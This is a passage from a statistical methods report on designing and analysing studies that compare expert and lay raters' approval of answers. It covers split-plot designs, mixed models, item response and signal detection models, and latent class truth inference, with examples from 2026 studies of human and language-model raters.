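Twelve readers in four blocks do better than six readers who read everything, with half the readings. The design in the last row is the closest to a comparison of expertise tiers. It needs twice as many readings as the two-block design and is still less efficient, because differences in the readers' severity don't cancel out of the comparison.

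Blocks also make it practical to use more items. Suppose the approval study has 400 answers instead of 100. If each of the twelve experts judges about 33 answers and each of the 40 lay raters judges 100, each answer gets one expert verdict and ten lay verdicts. The total number of judgements stays the same, but the detectable gap falls from 13 to about 10 points with the smaller rater variance, and from 18 to about 16 with the larger variance.

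The drawback is that somebody has to collect 400 answers and, for a study of false approval, check each one. *Paired split-plot designs of multireader multicase studies* (Chen, Gong and Gallas, 2018) identifies the same trade-off in radiology, where split-plot designs need more cases with a verified diagnosis. With a single expert verdict per answer, researchers also can't tell whether a surprising rejection reflects a flaw in the answer or one expert's quirk. They can still estimate the average gap, but will have trouble identifying which answers lay raters wrongly approved.

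Mall, Brennan and Mello-Thoms (2015), in *Implementation and value of using a split-plot reader design in a study*, found that a study can reach a given precision with fewer readers if it has more cases, and the other way round. They suggest split-plot designs for readers who are hard to recruit. That exchange works only above the floor that R_exp/n_exp sets. (How to balance the cost of experts against the cost of items is a matter for the section on budgets.)

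Every block needs raters from every tier, or the study is no longer paired.

### Mixed models, robust errors and the bootstrap

The data should have one row per verdict, with columns for the rater, item, tier and verdict. Three methods can then produce a standard error that accounts for the sampling of both raters and items, but each has different problems when there are few experts.

**Mixed models** estimate the variances in the formula directly. In the R package lme4, the model for an approval study is

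approve ~ tier + (1 | rater) + (tier | item).

The second term lets raters differ in severity, and the third lets items differ in both difficulty and gap. Writing the third term as (1 | item) leaves out the gap, which assumes that every item has the same one. In the example with four experts, this would shrink the standard error from 5.3 to about 4 points. Judd and colleagues warn of a similar error in published work, where analysts treat items as if each participant had a separate set, which hides the variation between items.

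Verdicts are yes or no, so many analysts prefer a logistic mixed model. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* (2026), for example, used the Obuchowski-Rockette method for the AUC and generalised linear mixed models for measures based on yes-or-no decisions. A logistic model gives the tier effect in log-odds, which analysts must convert to percentage points before comparing it with a gap. The software also usually relies on normal multipliers, which are too small with four experts.

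The model above also assumes one rater variance for both tiers, and with 40 lay raters and four experts the estimate comes almost entirely from the lay raters. If experts differ from one another more than lay raters do, the standard error will be too small. The analyst can give each tier its own variance, but four experts often aren't enough to estimate theirs. With the example's inputs, the estimate for the experts would be exactly zero in about one study in seven, and the model would then treat these four experts as interchangeable with all others. A Bayesian model with a sensible prior for the rater variance avoids the zero, but with four experts the prior will strongly influence the result.

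**Cluster-robust standard errors** make fewer assumptions because they need no model of how raters or items vary. The analyst calculates the gap as a simple difference in approval rates, with a standard error that allows any correlation between verdicts that share a rater or an item. The two-way version adds the variance from clustering by rater to the variance from clustering by item, then subtracts the part counted twice. It works well when there are many raters and many items.

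With few experts, the basic version underestimates the variance because it measures the experts' spread around their own average, which is always closer to them than the true average is. With four experts, their part of the variance is a quarter too small. Common software multiplies the variance by K/(K − 1), where K is the number of clusters, but it counts all 44 raters, so the correction is only 2%. Analysts need a correction that accounts for the small number of clusters in the expert tier, such as CR2, along with Satterthwaite degrees of freedom. These corrections are well established for clustering in one direction, but less so for clustering by raters and items at once. The subtraction can also produce a negative variance in a small study.

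**The two-way bootstrap** simulates repeating the study. It draws raters within each tier and, separately, items, both with replacement, then recalculates the gap from the drawn raters' verdicts on the drawn items. It repeats this several thousand times and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the gaps. Drawing single verdicts instead would separate verdicts that share a rater or an item and give a range that is far too narrow.

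The bootstrap is convenient for J and other statistics that have no simple formula, but it can't make up for having few experts. Resampling four experts can produce only 35 different panels, and one draw in 64 consists of the same person four times. The experts' part of the variance is again a quarter too small, but the two-way bootstrap also counts the residual noise up to three times. These errors partly cancel if experts are much alike, as with the smaller rater variance in the example, but the range will be too narrow if they differ a lot.

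#### With only a handful of experts

A simple check is to calculate each rater's approval rate and compare the two sets of rates with a t-test that allows for unequal variances. This treats the items as fixed, so it doesn't support conclusions about new answers, but it shows whether the gap is large compared with the differences between individual experts. Hillis and Schartz mention the Wilcoxon rank-sum test as an alternative, which uses only the raters' ranking by approval rate.

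The rank test also can't reach significance at the 5% level with three or fewer raters in each tier. If each of four experts approves fewer answers than every one of four lay raters, the two-sided p-value is 2/70, or 0.029. With three raters in each tier, the smallest possible p-value is 2/20, or 0.10, and with two it is 0.33. A study that small can report each expert's approval rate separately, which is more informative than an average with an unreliable confidence interval.

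### Simulate the study before running it

Published effect sizes are a poor basis for planning because they depend on how many items each person responded to. Brysbaert and Stevens show this with an experiment in which 1,020 people responded to 420 words. When they averaged each person's responses over 20 words, the standardised effect (Cohen's d, the difference divided by the standard deviation) was 0.19. When they averaged over all 420, it was 0.87, because averaging over more words reduces noise. An approval study that takes its expected d from earlier research with more items per rater will therefore be too small.

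Power formulas can be too optimistic as well. For the same experiment, a calculator based on the 2014 formulas put the requirement for 80% power at about 96 words with 40 participants. When Brysbaert and Stevens drew samples of 40 participants and 100 words from the real data, they found an average power of 70%. Reaction times are noisier and more skewed than approval rates, so the shortfall may differ in an approval study.

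Researchers can do the same for their own design, using variances estimated from a pilot study or a range of assumed values. They simulate a population of raters and items with the chosen R, G and S, draw, say, four experts, 40 lay raters and 100 items, generate verdicts and run the planned analysis, then repeat this several thousand times. Power is the share of these simulated studies that find a significant gap. It helps to run the simulation with a true gap of zero first, to check the false-positive rate. If an analysis then finds a significant gap in 12% of the simulated studies instead of 5%, researchers need another analysis or more experts.

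## What do item response models add to raw approval rates?

Raw scores are hard to compare when raters have judged different items. Suppose two experts in a split-plot study each judge a separate block of 33 answers. One judges 27 correctly (82%) and the other 22 (67%). The second expert may be less able, or her block may have been harder. *Item response theory*, a family of models from educational testing, can separate these explanations because it estimates rater ability and item difficulty together.

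Its simplest form is the Rasch model:

log-odds of a correct judgement = rater's ability − item's difficulty.

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so zero means an even chance. A rater with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of judging an item of difficulty 0 correctly, but only a 27% chance with an item of difficulty 2. The two experts' scores differ by about 0.8 log-odds. If lay raters judged both blocks and found the second block 0.8 harder, the experts are probably about equally able.

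When every rater judges every item, ability estimates from the basic Rasch model rank raters exactly as their raw scores do, so the model adds little. Its extensions are more useful because they can show whether experts are stricter or more discerning than lay raters, and on which items the groups differ.

The *two-parameter model* gives each item a slope as well:

log-odds of a correct judgement = item's slope × (rater's ability − item's difficulty).

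Textbooks call this slope the item's "discrimination", but this report uses that word only for raters. If two raters' abilities are half a unit below and half a unit above an item's difficulty, their chances of judging it correctly are 38% and 62% with a slope of 1, and 27% and 73% with a slope of 2. If the slope is negative, more able raters are marked wrong more often, which is a good reason to check the item's reference label.

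Slopes take a lot of data to estimate. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* estimates difficulties and slopes for more than 5,000 benchmark questions from the answers of 192 language models, but few studies can recruit 192 specialists. With a handful of experts, the shortage of data is reason enough to leave the slopes out. Some researchers also object to slopes on principle. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) explain that the Rasch tradition treats poor fit as information about the items or raters, not as a reason to change the model.

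### Tier as a predictor of ability

To compare tiers, the analyst splits each rater's ability into two parts:

rater's ability = mean ability of her tier + her own deviation from it.

The model assumes that the deviations within a tier follow a normal distribution and estimates its spread. In lme4, this is

right ~ tier + (1 | rater) + (1 | item),

with a logistic link, where "right" is 1 for a correct judgement and 0 for an incorrect one. The coefficient for tier is the difference in mean ability.

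Groups of raters can differ clearly in mean ability and still overlap considerably. Suppose lay raters have a mean ability of 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and experts a mean of 1.45 with a standard deviation of 0.4. A randomly chosen lay rater will have higher ability than a randomly chosen expert about one time in eight.

The model also pulls each rater's estimate towards the mean for their tier, more strongly when the rater has judged few items. Zloteanu and Vuorre (2024), in *A Tutorial for Deception Detection Analysis*, recommend this *shrinkage* for studies in which people judge whether speakers are lying. Shrinkage moderates extreme scores, which counteracts the regression to the mean that occurs when raters are sorted by score.

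### "Judged correctly" or "approved"

The models above record whether each verdict was right, which requires a reference label for every item. (Other models infer the labels from the verdicts themselves; the next section covers them.) An analyst without labels can record only whether the rater approved the item:

log-odds of approval = item's appeal − rater's severity.

Here the rated item takes the place of the test-taker, and the rater takes the place of the test question. Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues do the same in a model of human annotation, treating the annotated texts as the "persons".

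This is the yes-or-no case of the *many-facet Rasch model*, which researchers have long used for examiners who mark essays or oral exams. For ratings on a scale, such as 1 to 5, its usual form is

log-odds of category k rather than k − 1 = quality of the answer − difficulty of the criterion − severity of the rater − threshold for k.

The model estimates each facet separately, including the criterion, which might be accuracy or clarity. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) also lets the thresholds differ between raters to find people who avoid both ends of the scale.

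The "approved" coding can't show which raters are right, because a fluent wrong answer may appeal to raters more than a clumsy correct one. In the opening example, lay approval of 75% corresponds to log-odds of 1.10, and expert approval of 61% corresponds to 0.45. The discerning experts and the strict ones therefore both appear about 0.65 more severe than the lay raters.

The "judged correctly" coding has a different weakness, because a rater's severity affects her apparent ability. *Deceptively simple* describes the problem for lie detection. Somebody who tends to believe people will score above 50% if most of the statements are true, even if she can't detect lies at all. In approval studies, the mix of correct and incorrect answers can even change which tier looks abler:

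| Share of answers that are correct | Lay raters' verdicts that are right | Strict experts' verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 49% | 56% |
| 60% | 67% | 63% |
| 90% | 81% | 68% |

The raters' true and false approval rates are the same in every row. The strict experts do better when most answers are wrong, since rejecting an answer is then usually right. A model with a single ability for each rater can't represent this properly, because leniency makes correct answers easier to judge and incorrect ones harder.

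### Separating discrimination from severity

*Signal detection theory* gives each rater both a discrimination and a severity. It assumes that every answer leaves the rater with an impression of how correct it seems, and that she approves the answer if the impression exceeds her threshold. Impressions of correct and incorrect answers each follow a normal distribution with the same spread. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"):

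d′ = Φ⁻¹(true approval rate) − Φ⁻¹(false approval rate),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching point on the standard normal distribution. For lay raters, d′ is 1.04 − 0.25, or about 0.78.

The same quantity is the slope in a *probit regression*, which uses Φ⁻¹ of the approval probability instead of its log-odds:

Φ⁻¹(probability of approval) = tier's intercept + tier's d′ × X,

where X is +½ for a correct answer and −½ for an incorrect one. The intercept measures leniency, so a stricter tier has a lower one.

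| Raters | Approval | Intercept | d′ | Chance that a random correct answer seems better than a random incorrect one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay raters | 75% | 0.64 | 0.78 | 71% |
| Discerning experts | 61% | 0.18 | 1.71 | 89% |
| Merely stricter experts | 61% | 0.23 | 0.59 | 66% |

Both expert groups have much lower intercepts than the lay raters, but only the discerning experts have a higher d′. The main effect of tier in the regression is therefore about −0.4 or −0.5 for either group, while the interaction between tier and correctness is +0.93 for the discerning experts and −0.20 for the strict ones. Researchers who want to claim that their experts notice more than lay raters need to test this interaction.

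If the analyst codes X as 1 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones, the slopes stay the same, but the intercept becomes Φ⁻¹ of the false approval rate. The main effect of tier then reflects a difference in false approval rather than in general severity.

A lower false approval rate can reflect strictness rather than better discrimination. If the lay raters kept their d′ of 0.78 and raised their threshold until they approved 61% of answers, their false approval rate would fall from 60% to 43%, but their true approval rate would also fall, from 85% to 73%. The discerning experts approve 25% of the incorrect answers and still approve 85% of the correct ones, so strictness can't explain their advantage.

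Tops, Callens and colleagues (2014), in *Metacognition for Spelling in Higher Education Students with Dyslexia*, used signal detection to compare 100 students with dyslexia and 100 without, asking them how sure they were of their spelling. The students with dyslexia were less proficient but placed their thresholds no worse. Raw confidence ratings would have mixed proficiency with threshold placement.

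#### Letting raters and items vary

A mixed model allows both discrimination and severity to differ between raters:

approve ~ correct × tier + (correct | rater) + (tier | item),

with a probit link. (In R, the × is an asterisk.) The third term lets each item have its own appeal in each tier. Zloteanu and Vuorre recommend models of this kind because speakers differ as much as judges do. People in lie-detection studies are right about 54% of the time, and Zloteanu and Vuorre cite a suggestion that a few obvious liars account for the excess over chance. A few obvious errors could have the same effect in an approval study.

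The mixed model also handles perfect scores. If an expert sees five incorrect answers and rejects them all, her false approval rate is zero, and the formula gives her an infinite d′. Shrinkage makes her estimate finite by using data from the rest of her tier. Even an expert who judges all 100 answers in the example has a standard error of about 0.3 for her d′. If the true values in her tier have a standard deviation of 0.3, the model moves her estimate about halfway to the tier's mean.

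Pooled approval rates understate d′ when raters' thresholds and items vary. If the combined standard deviation of this variation is 0.75 on the probit scale, a d′ of 0.78 from pooled rates corresponds to about 0.98 for a typical rater and item. A pooled d′ from one study is therefore not directly comparable with a mixed-model d′ from another.

With few experts, the software may warn that it can't estimate how their slopes vary. *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases* used a similar formula and left out varying slopes when such warnings appeared. In a study with four experts, leaving out varying slopes means assuming that all experts are equally discerning, which makes the difference between tiers look more certain than it is.

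Wrong reference labels also lower d′, and they lower it most for the best raters. If one label in ten is wrong at random, the discerning experts' d′ falls from 1.71 to 1.30 and the lay raters' from 0.78 to 0.62, so the difference between them shrinks by about a quarter. The assumption that both kinds of impression have the same spread may also be false, and checking it requires confidence ratings because two approval rates per tier aren't enough.

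### Finding the items that divide the tiers

Severity and d′ describe a whole tier. To find particular answers that lay raters and experts see differently, analysts can add a term for each item:

experts' log-odds of approval = item's appeal − experts' severity + item-by-tier term.

The *differential functioning* term measures how far the tiers differ on an item beyond what their overall severity predicts. Test developers use it to find questions that are unusually hard for one group of students. In the invented answers below, experts are 0.65 more severe than lay raters.

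| Answer | Lay approval | Expert approval predicted from severity | Actual expert approval | Item-by-tier term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 68% | 66% | −0.1 |
| B | 80% | 68% | 25% | −1.8 |
| C | 60% | 44% | 60% | +0.65 |

The experts' severity explains Answer A's 14-point gap. Answer B may look right to lay raters but be wrong. Answer C has no gap, but its interaction term is large because the experts approved it more often than their severity would predict.

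The terms are relative to the average item, so a problem that affects every answer ends up in the severity estimate instead. They also don't show which tier is right. In the opening example, the discerning experts and the lay raters approve correct answers equally often but differ sharply on incorrect ones. A model without reference labels would average this difference over all items, giving correct answers positive terms on average and incorrect ones negative terms. Answers with large negative terms are good candidates for checking. If the model already includes correctness, the terms identify answers on which the tiers differ more than usual for correct or incorrect answers.

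#### Why four experts give noisy flags

With four experts per item, most of these terms will be very imprecise. Suppose each expert has a 68% chance of approving an ordinary answer. There is then a 10% chance that at most one of the four approves it, so in a study of 100 ordinary answers, about ten would look like answer B by luck alone.

A stricter test removes nearly all the false flags, but usually the real ones too. All four experts will reject an ordinary answer about 1% of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by the number of tests, here 100, so it requires a probability below 0.05%. Four experts can't reach that even if they all reject an answer. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is more lenient, because it limits the expected share of false flags among all flags. In this example, it would flag unanimous rejections only if there were at least 21 of them. With twelve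 experts, any answer that ten or more reject would pass even the Bonferroni correction. (These figures use one-sided tests and treat the prediction from the lay verdicts as exact.)

Shrinkage gives a better estimate for each item without a yes-or-no flag. If one of four experts approves an answer when the model predicts 68%, the raw term is about −1.85, with a standard error of roughly 1.1. If true terms have a standard deviation of 0.8 across items, shrinkage reduces the estimate to about −0.66. The next expert then has an estimated 52% chance of approving the answer, compared with the raw rate of 25%. If three of twelve experts had approved it, the estimate would be about 40%.

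Researchers should report this uncertainty for each item. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026), for example, reports a 95% credible interval for how far each rater's standard shifts on each item in a clinical skills exam.

Tests are harder to interpret without a correction for multiple comparisons. Sachdeva and Boudol had nine language models rate social media comments with ten survey questions about hatefulness, and tested whether each model was unusually strict or lenient on each question. They count 30 of the 90 terms as significant, but their loosest threshold is 10%, at which chance alone would produce about nine. There is probably a real pattern, since all the models applied the overall "hate speech" label more readily than expected, but some of the individual results may well be false positives. Sachdeva and Boudol also tested whether the models' strictness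 depended on the group a comment targeted, and there they tested all 126 terms jointly. A joint test is a sensible first step in a tier study, because it can show that the tiers differ on some items even when there are too few data to show which.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) ranked 12 language models by how well their essay scores agreed with human scores, then adjusted each model's scores for severity. Sixteen pairs of models swapped places after the adjustment. The largest swap was 0.029 on the agreement scale, but when the adjustments were randomly shuffled, the largest swap was anything up to 0.107 in 95% of trials. None of the 16 swaps was therefore evidence that severity had distorted the ranking.

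### Shared items, zero points and fit

A Rasch model needs a zero point, because adding 1 to every rater's ability and every item's difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged. *DRIVE-T* (2025), which uses raters' scores to choose questions for a test of chart reading, sets the average rater severity and the average task difficulty to zero. In a study of tiers, setting the average severity to zero separately in each tier would erase the difference between tiers that the study is meant to measure. The analyst should instead estimate a mean for each tier and constrain the raters' deviations from that mean to average zero.

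Raters in different tiers also need to judge some of the same answers. If each tier judges a separate set, the model can't separate the experts' strictness from the appeal of the answers, unless the researchers assigned the answers at random and are willing to assume that the sets are alike. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish warn that having several ratings per answer doesn't solve this if separate groups of raters never overlap.

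Even if every block of a split-plot study includes raters from both tiers, comparing experts from different blocks requires a link between the blocks, such as ten answers that everybody judges.

Analysts should then check how well each rater's verdicts fit the model. The usual measures are *outfit* and *infit*, both of which are close to 1 if the verdicts vary as much as the model predicts. To calculate outfit, analysts divide each squared difference between verdict and prediction by its expected variance, then average the results. Infit gives less weight to items with a predicted chance of approval near 0% or 100%. Suppose a rater judges 20 answers. Her verdicts vary as much as predicted on 19 of them, each with a 70% predicted chance of approval, but she rejects one with a predicted chance of 95%. That rejection raises her outfit to about 1.9 but her infit to only about 1.2.

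A good rater can have a high outfit statistic because she clicked the wrong button or was the only one to notice a subtle error. Automatically removing raters with high outfit could exclude the most perceptive experts, so researchers should look at the surprising verdicts first.

Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested four estimation methods in 18,000 simulated conditions based on six AI benchmarks. The classical methods could become impractical on large benchmarks. The faster methods could give unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few AI models or when the models' abilities weren't normally distributed. A pool of 40 lay raters and four experts could likewise be too small and not normally distributed. Including tier as a predictor helps with the distribution, because the model then assumes normality only within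 each tier, but it doesn't make up for having so few experts. If 70% of raters approve an item, the standard error of its estimated appeal is about 0.35 in log-odds with 40 lay raters and about 1.1 with four experts.

### What the 2026 studies of raters found

Several studies in 2026 applied many-facet Rasch models to people or language models that rate text. None of the four discussed here included expertise tier as a predictor, but their results are relevant to building a model that does.

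Raters who look equally good by other measures can differ widely in severity. In Sunkavalli's study, the 12 language models scored 977 Brazilian student essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Their correlations with human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, but the most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human scores and the most severe averaged 189 points below. Correlation can't detect this difference in severity because it doesn't change when a rater takes the same number of points off every essay.

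On a set of English essays, two people trained to apply the same scoring guide differed in average severity by no more than 1% of the scale, while 11 language models were spread over 15–33% of it. Comparing two people with 11 models exaggerates the contrast somewhat, but the models' standard deviation was also 8 to 15 times as large as the one implied by the human pair. Crowdworkers and specialists who have never practised together could differ much more than these two raters, so researchers should estimate severity in their own pilot.

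A single severity figure may also be too simple, because a rater's severity may depend on the quality of the work. Sunkavalli found that the language models were harsher on better essays in two of the four English sets, with no such pattern in the third and the opposite in the fourth. To avoid regression to the mean, Sunkavalli sorted the essays by one person's scores and compared the models' scores with another person's. Studies of expertise tiers could use the same method to check whether experts are especially strict on good answers or on poor ones.

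Adjusting for severity has limited benefits. When Sunkavalli used 100 human-scored essays to correct each model's average, the typical error fell from 191 to 160 points. The correction removed the constant offset but not the disagreement about individual essays. For the same reason, a company could adjust its lay raters' approval rate to match the experts' and still not learn which answers the experts would have rejected.

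Sachdeva and Boudol estimated the severity of nine language models using 70 comments, each with more than 200 human annotations. They kept the comments' hatefulness scores fixed at values already set by people's ratings. All nine models labeled comments hateful more readily than the median person. In a study of expertise tiers, this *anchoring* could let many lay raters establish each answer's appeal before a few experts judged it. But it assumes that answers have the same relative appeal to both groups, which such a study should test. Anchoring only on answers with a known, obvious verdict would be safer.

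The same study also reversed the order of the survey questions. Most models became less likely to give hateful ratings, and the change was significant for four of them. For one model, the odds of moving up to the next, more hateful rating fell by nearly half. If the two tiers in a human study answered the questions in different orders, an effect like this could be mistaken for a difference in expertise.

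Human raters can differ in severity as well. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish analysed 6,312 ratings from 15 trained raters of news summaries, which came from 19 sources, most of them language models. Three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. By raw averages, the model T5 did better than any other model. After adjustment for rater severity, two models trained on human feedback moved ahead of both T5 and the human-written summaries.

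That change in ranking is less convincing than it sounds. Most raters judged all 19 summaries of each article they were given, so a severe rater should have lowered every source's scores by about the same amount. The joint model with source as a facet could not be estimated, so the analysis fitted a separate model to each source. Separate models don't share a zero point unless they are linked, and a difference in zero points could change the ranking. The paper describes its results as a proof of concept.

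Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, come closest to comparing tiers. They used 1,600 summaries rated by three experts and five crowd workers, and pooled all eight people in one Rasch model with a severity for each. They fitted another model to ratings from language models. For the seven larger language models, the rank correlation with the pooled human estimates of quality was 0.41. It rose to 0.69 when they kept only the experts.

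The language models were the same in both comparisons, so the difference comes from the crowd workers. Their ratings may have been noisier, or they may have valued different things in a summary. A separate severity for each rater can't correct for either, since it only shifts that person's ratings up or down. The pooled model also passed the usual overall checks, with a residual mean close to 0 and a standard deviation close to 1. A study that pools its tiers can therefore miss the difference between them even when its model appears to fit well. Fitting each tier separately, or adding tier and item-by-tier terms to the joint model, would show the difference.

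## Can the truth be inferred from the raters' own judgements?

Often nobody has checked which answers are correct, but statisticians can still estimate error rates by comparing the raters with one another. An answer that most raters approve is probably correct, and a rater who often disagrees with the rest probably makes many mistakes. *Latent class models* use this reasoning to estimate both whether each answer is correct and how often each rater errs. They can be very useful when raters make mistakes independently, but if a persuasive answer misleads a whole tier of raters, the models can assign near-certain probability to the wrong label.

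### The Dawid-Skene model

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed the standard latent class model to estimate how often observers make errors in patient records when nobody knows the true entry. The model gives each item a hidden true label and each rater a table with the probability of each verdict given each true label. For approval, the table has only two free numbers per rater, the true approval rate and the false approval rate.

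Li and Yu (2014) call this the "two-coin" model in *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing*. A simpler "one-coin" version assumes that each rater is equally accurate on correct and incorrect answers, so it can't represent a lenient rater.

If analysts knew the labels, they could easily calculate the error rates, and if they knew the error rates, they could calculate the probable labels. The *expectation-maximisation* (EM) algorithm starts with a guess and alternates between the two:

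1. Label each answer by majority vote.
2. Calculate the share of correct answers, C, and each rater's two approval rates, as if the current labels were true.
3. Use these rates to calculate the probability that each answer is correct.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, counting an answer with a 38% probability as 0.38 of a correct answer and 0.62 of an incorrect one, until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose two lay raters approve an answer and an expert rejects it. As in the opening example, C is 0.6, lay raters approve 85% of correct answers and 60% of incorrect ones, and experts approve 85% and 25%. Step 3 compares two products:

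- if the answer is correct: 0.6 × 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.065
- if it is incorrect: 0.4 × 0.60 × 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.108

The probability that the answer is correct is 0.065/(0.065 + 0.108), or 38%. Most raters approved it, but the model gives more weight to the expert because her rejections are more informative.

Each round of EM either raises the *log-likelihood* or leaves it unchanged. The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to all the observed verdicts, so a value closer to zero means a better fit. Dawid and Skene call the method "slow but sure". But Li and Yu point out that the likelihood can have several peaks, and EM may stop at one that isn't the highest.

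The gain over simple voting is often small. *Truth Inference at Scale* (Li, Rubinstein and Cohn, 2019) compared methods on ten crowdsourced datasets. Majority vote was more accurate than most of the existing models, and models with a full error table for each rater did worse than majority vote on average. Such models help more when each item has three labels or fewer, or when many raters are careless. They have little to correct when each item has five or more labels from mostly good raters.

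### Shared error tables and item difficulty

A study with 44 raters has 88 approval rates to estimate, and an expert who has judged only ten answers provides very little data for estimating hers. Analysts can instead give everyone in a tier the same table, which leaves only four rates to estimate. Li and colleagues describe models that sort raters into groups with similar tables, and an intermediate version in which each rater's table can differ somewhat from the group's. Here the tiers can serve as the groups, so a sensible default is the intermediate version, which shrinks each rater's rates towards the tier's average.

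The Dawid-Skene model also treats all correct answers as equally hard to judge, and all incorrect ones too. GLAD, which borrows from item response theory, adds a difficulty for each item:

probability of a correct verdict = σ(rater's ability ÷ item's difficulty),

where σ is the logistic function. A rater with an ability of 1 judges an item of difficulty 1 correctly 73% of the time, and an item of difficulty 4 correctly 56% of the time. As difficulty rises, this probability falls towards 50% but never goes below it unless the rater's ability is negative. In GLAD, a difficult answer therefore makes competent raters guess. It can't make most of them choose the same wrong verdict, which is what a persuasive error does.

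*Regularized Minimax Conditional Entropy for Crowdsourcing* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2015) allows for this by giving each item its own error table, so an incorrect answer can have a high chance of approval whoever judges it. But the model can then account for ten approvals by either a correct answer or an incorrect one that attracts approval. Without other information, both explanations may fit the ratings equally well.

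### Independent errors and three raters

Multiplying the raters' probabilities, as in step 3, assumes *conditional independence*, which means that once we know whether an answer is correct, one rater's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. *Latent Class Analysis* (Koukounari, Jamil and colleagues, 2021) explains how this assumption can fail for medical tests. Two tests based on the same biological principle can give a false positive for the same reason, and several tests may all miss a mild infection. Similarly, lay raters who judge answers by their fluency may make the same mistakes.

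The assumption matters more as a tier grows. Suppose ten lay raters approve an answer and two experts reject it, with the same rates as before. Each lay approval multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by 0.85/0.60 = 1.42, and each expert rejection multiplies them by 0.15/0.75 = 0.2. Starting from 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, the odds become about 1.95, a 66% chance that the answer is correct. If all ten lay raters relied on one shared impression, their approvals should count only once, and the chance would be 8%. The 66% figure would then be wrong even if every rater's error rates were known exactly.

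Even with independent errors, the model needs at least three raters who have judged the same answers. Koukounari and colleagues give the number of degrees of freedom left for checking the model's fit with p tests as

2^p − 2p − 2.

Two raters would give −2 degrees of freedom, so the data can't determine all the unknowns. Three give zero, so the model can estimate every rate, but the analyst can't test it because it always fits perfectly.

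The raters must also do better than chance, meaning that they approve correct answers more often than incorrect ones. Swapping "correct" and "incorrect" in any solution gives another that fits the verdicts equally well, and this assumption rules out the swapped version.

### Persuasive answers

The next example meets both conditions but violates independence. Ten lay raters and two experts judge 100 answers:

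- 40 are correct, and everybody approves them.
- 30 are plainly wrong, and everybody rejects them.
- 30 are persuasive but wrong. All ten lay raters approve them, and both experts reject them.

Majority vote labels the 30 persuasive answers correct. In step 2, the lay raters therefore seem perfect, while the experts seem to have rejected 30 of 70 correct answers, a false rejection rate of 43%. Under these estimates a lay rater never approves an incorrect answer, so step 3 leaves the labels unchanged and EM stops.

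| | Persuasive answers labelled correct | Persuasive answers labelled incorrect (the truth) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of correct answers | 70% | 40% |
| Lay true and false approval rates | 100% and 0% | 100% and 50% |
| Expert true and false approval rates | 57% and 0% | 100% and 0% |
| Log-likelihood | −157 | −483 |

The wrong solution fits far better, so more iterations or a better search won't help. In the true solution, each lay rater approves half of the incorrect answers, and under independence their judgements are treated as separate coin tosses. Any particular result of ten tosses has a probability of 1/1,024, yet the ten lay raters agree unanimously on all 60 incorrect answers. This accounts for 416 of the 483 points.

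Starting EM from the experts' verdicts instead of the majority vote doesn't reliably help either. EM would stay at the true solution if rates could be exactly 0% or 100%. But analysts often add one imaginary verdict to each cell of each table, to avoid treating a rate from a small sample as certain. With this addition, EM's estimated probability that the persuasive answers are correct is 24% after one round and 99% after two.

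#### A stable ranking can be wrong

*STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) uses the Dawid-Skene model to rank AI systems. It starts from majority vote and uses prior distributions to keep the error tables away from extreme values. It keeps each answer's probabilities instead of assigning a final label, so an answer with a 70% chance of being correct earns its system 0.7 points. The aim is a ranking that changes little when some raters are left out.

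In MT-Bench, their hardest human dataset, 65 people made about 6,700 judgements of six language models. When the team repeatedly left out some of the raters, the average standard deviation of a model's rank was 0.259 with majority vote, 0.223 with a version of Dawid-Skene that chooses one label per answer, and 0.197 with StableVal. With all raters included, majority vote and StableVal ranked the six models in the same order. All three methods were perfectly stable on two easier datasets. On a medical dataset with only two raters and 39 responses, StableVal was the least stable (0.587, compared with 0.503 for each of the others).

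In simulations with known labels, the Dawid-Skene version estimated the systems' scores most accurately in every setting. Bonagiri and colleagues write that StableVal consistently had smaller errors than majority vote, but their results contradict this in several settings, including the one with three labels per item.

Stability is a reasonable goal if the same company will hire different raters next month, but it is weak evidence of correctness when raters share an error. In the persuasive example, any six of the twelve raters include at least four lay raters, so the majority would always approve the persuasive answers. The ranking would be perfectly stable but could still favour a system that produces such answers. Bonagiri and colleagues list correlated biases among the limits of their method because it assumes conditional independence.

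#### Checks of fit can blame the experts

Analysts usually look for shared errors by comparing each pair of raters' observed rate of agreement with the rate the fitted model predicts. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) tested this approach on simulated medical data in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*. They gave four tests to simulated patients and made tests 1 and 2 share errors among the sick. They fitted the independence model to 1,000 datasets for each of 504 combinations of settings.

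The check flagged tests 1 and 2 in only 12.1% of datasets, but it flagged tests 3 and 4, which shared no errors, in 64.9%. The independence model tends to fit whichever pair agrees most by treating both tests as accurate, so the misfit appears in other pairs. In one setting, the model predicted that tests 1 and 2 would agree on 86% of patients, close to the actual 87%, but it predicted 79% for tests 3 and 4, which agreed on 82%.

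The same thing happens in the persuasive example. The wrong solution predicts the lay raters' agreement perfectly, but it predicts that the two experts will agree on only 66% of the 100 answers, when in fact they agree on all of them. An analyst would conclude that the experts, rather than the lay raters, share errors.

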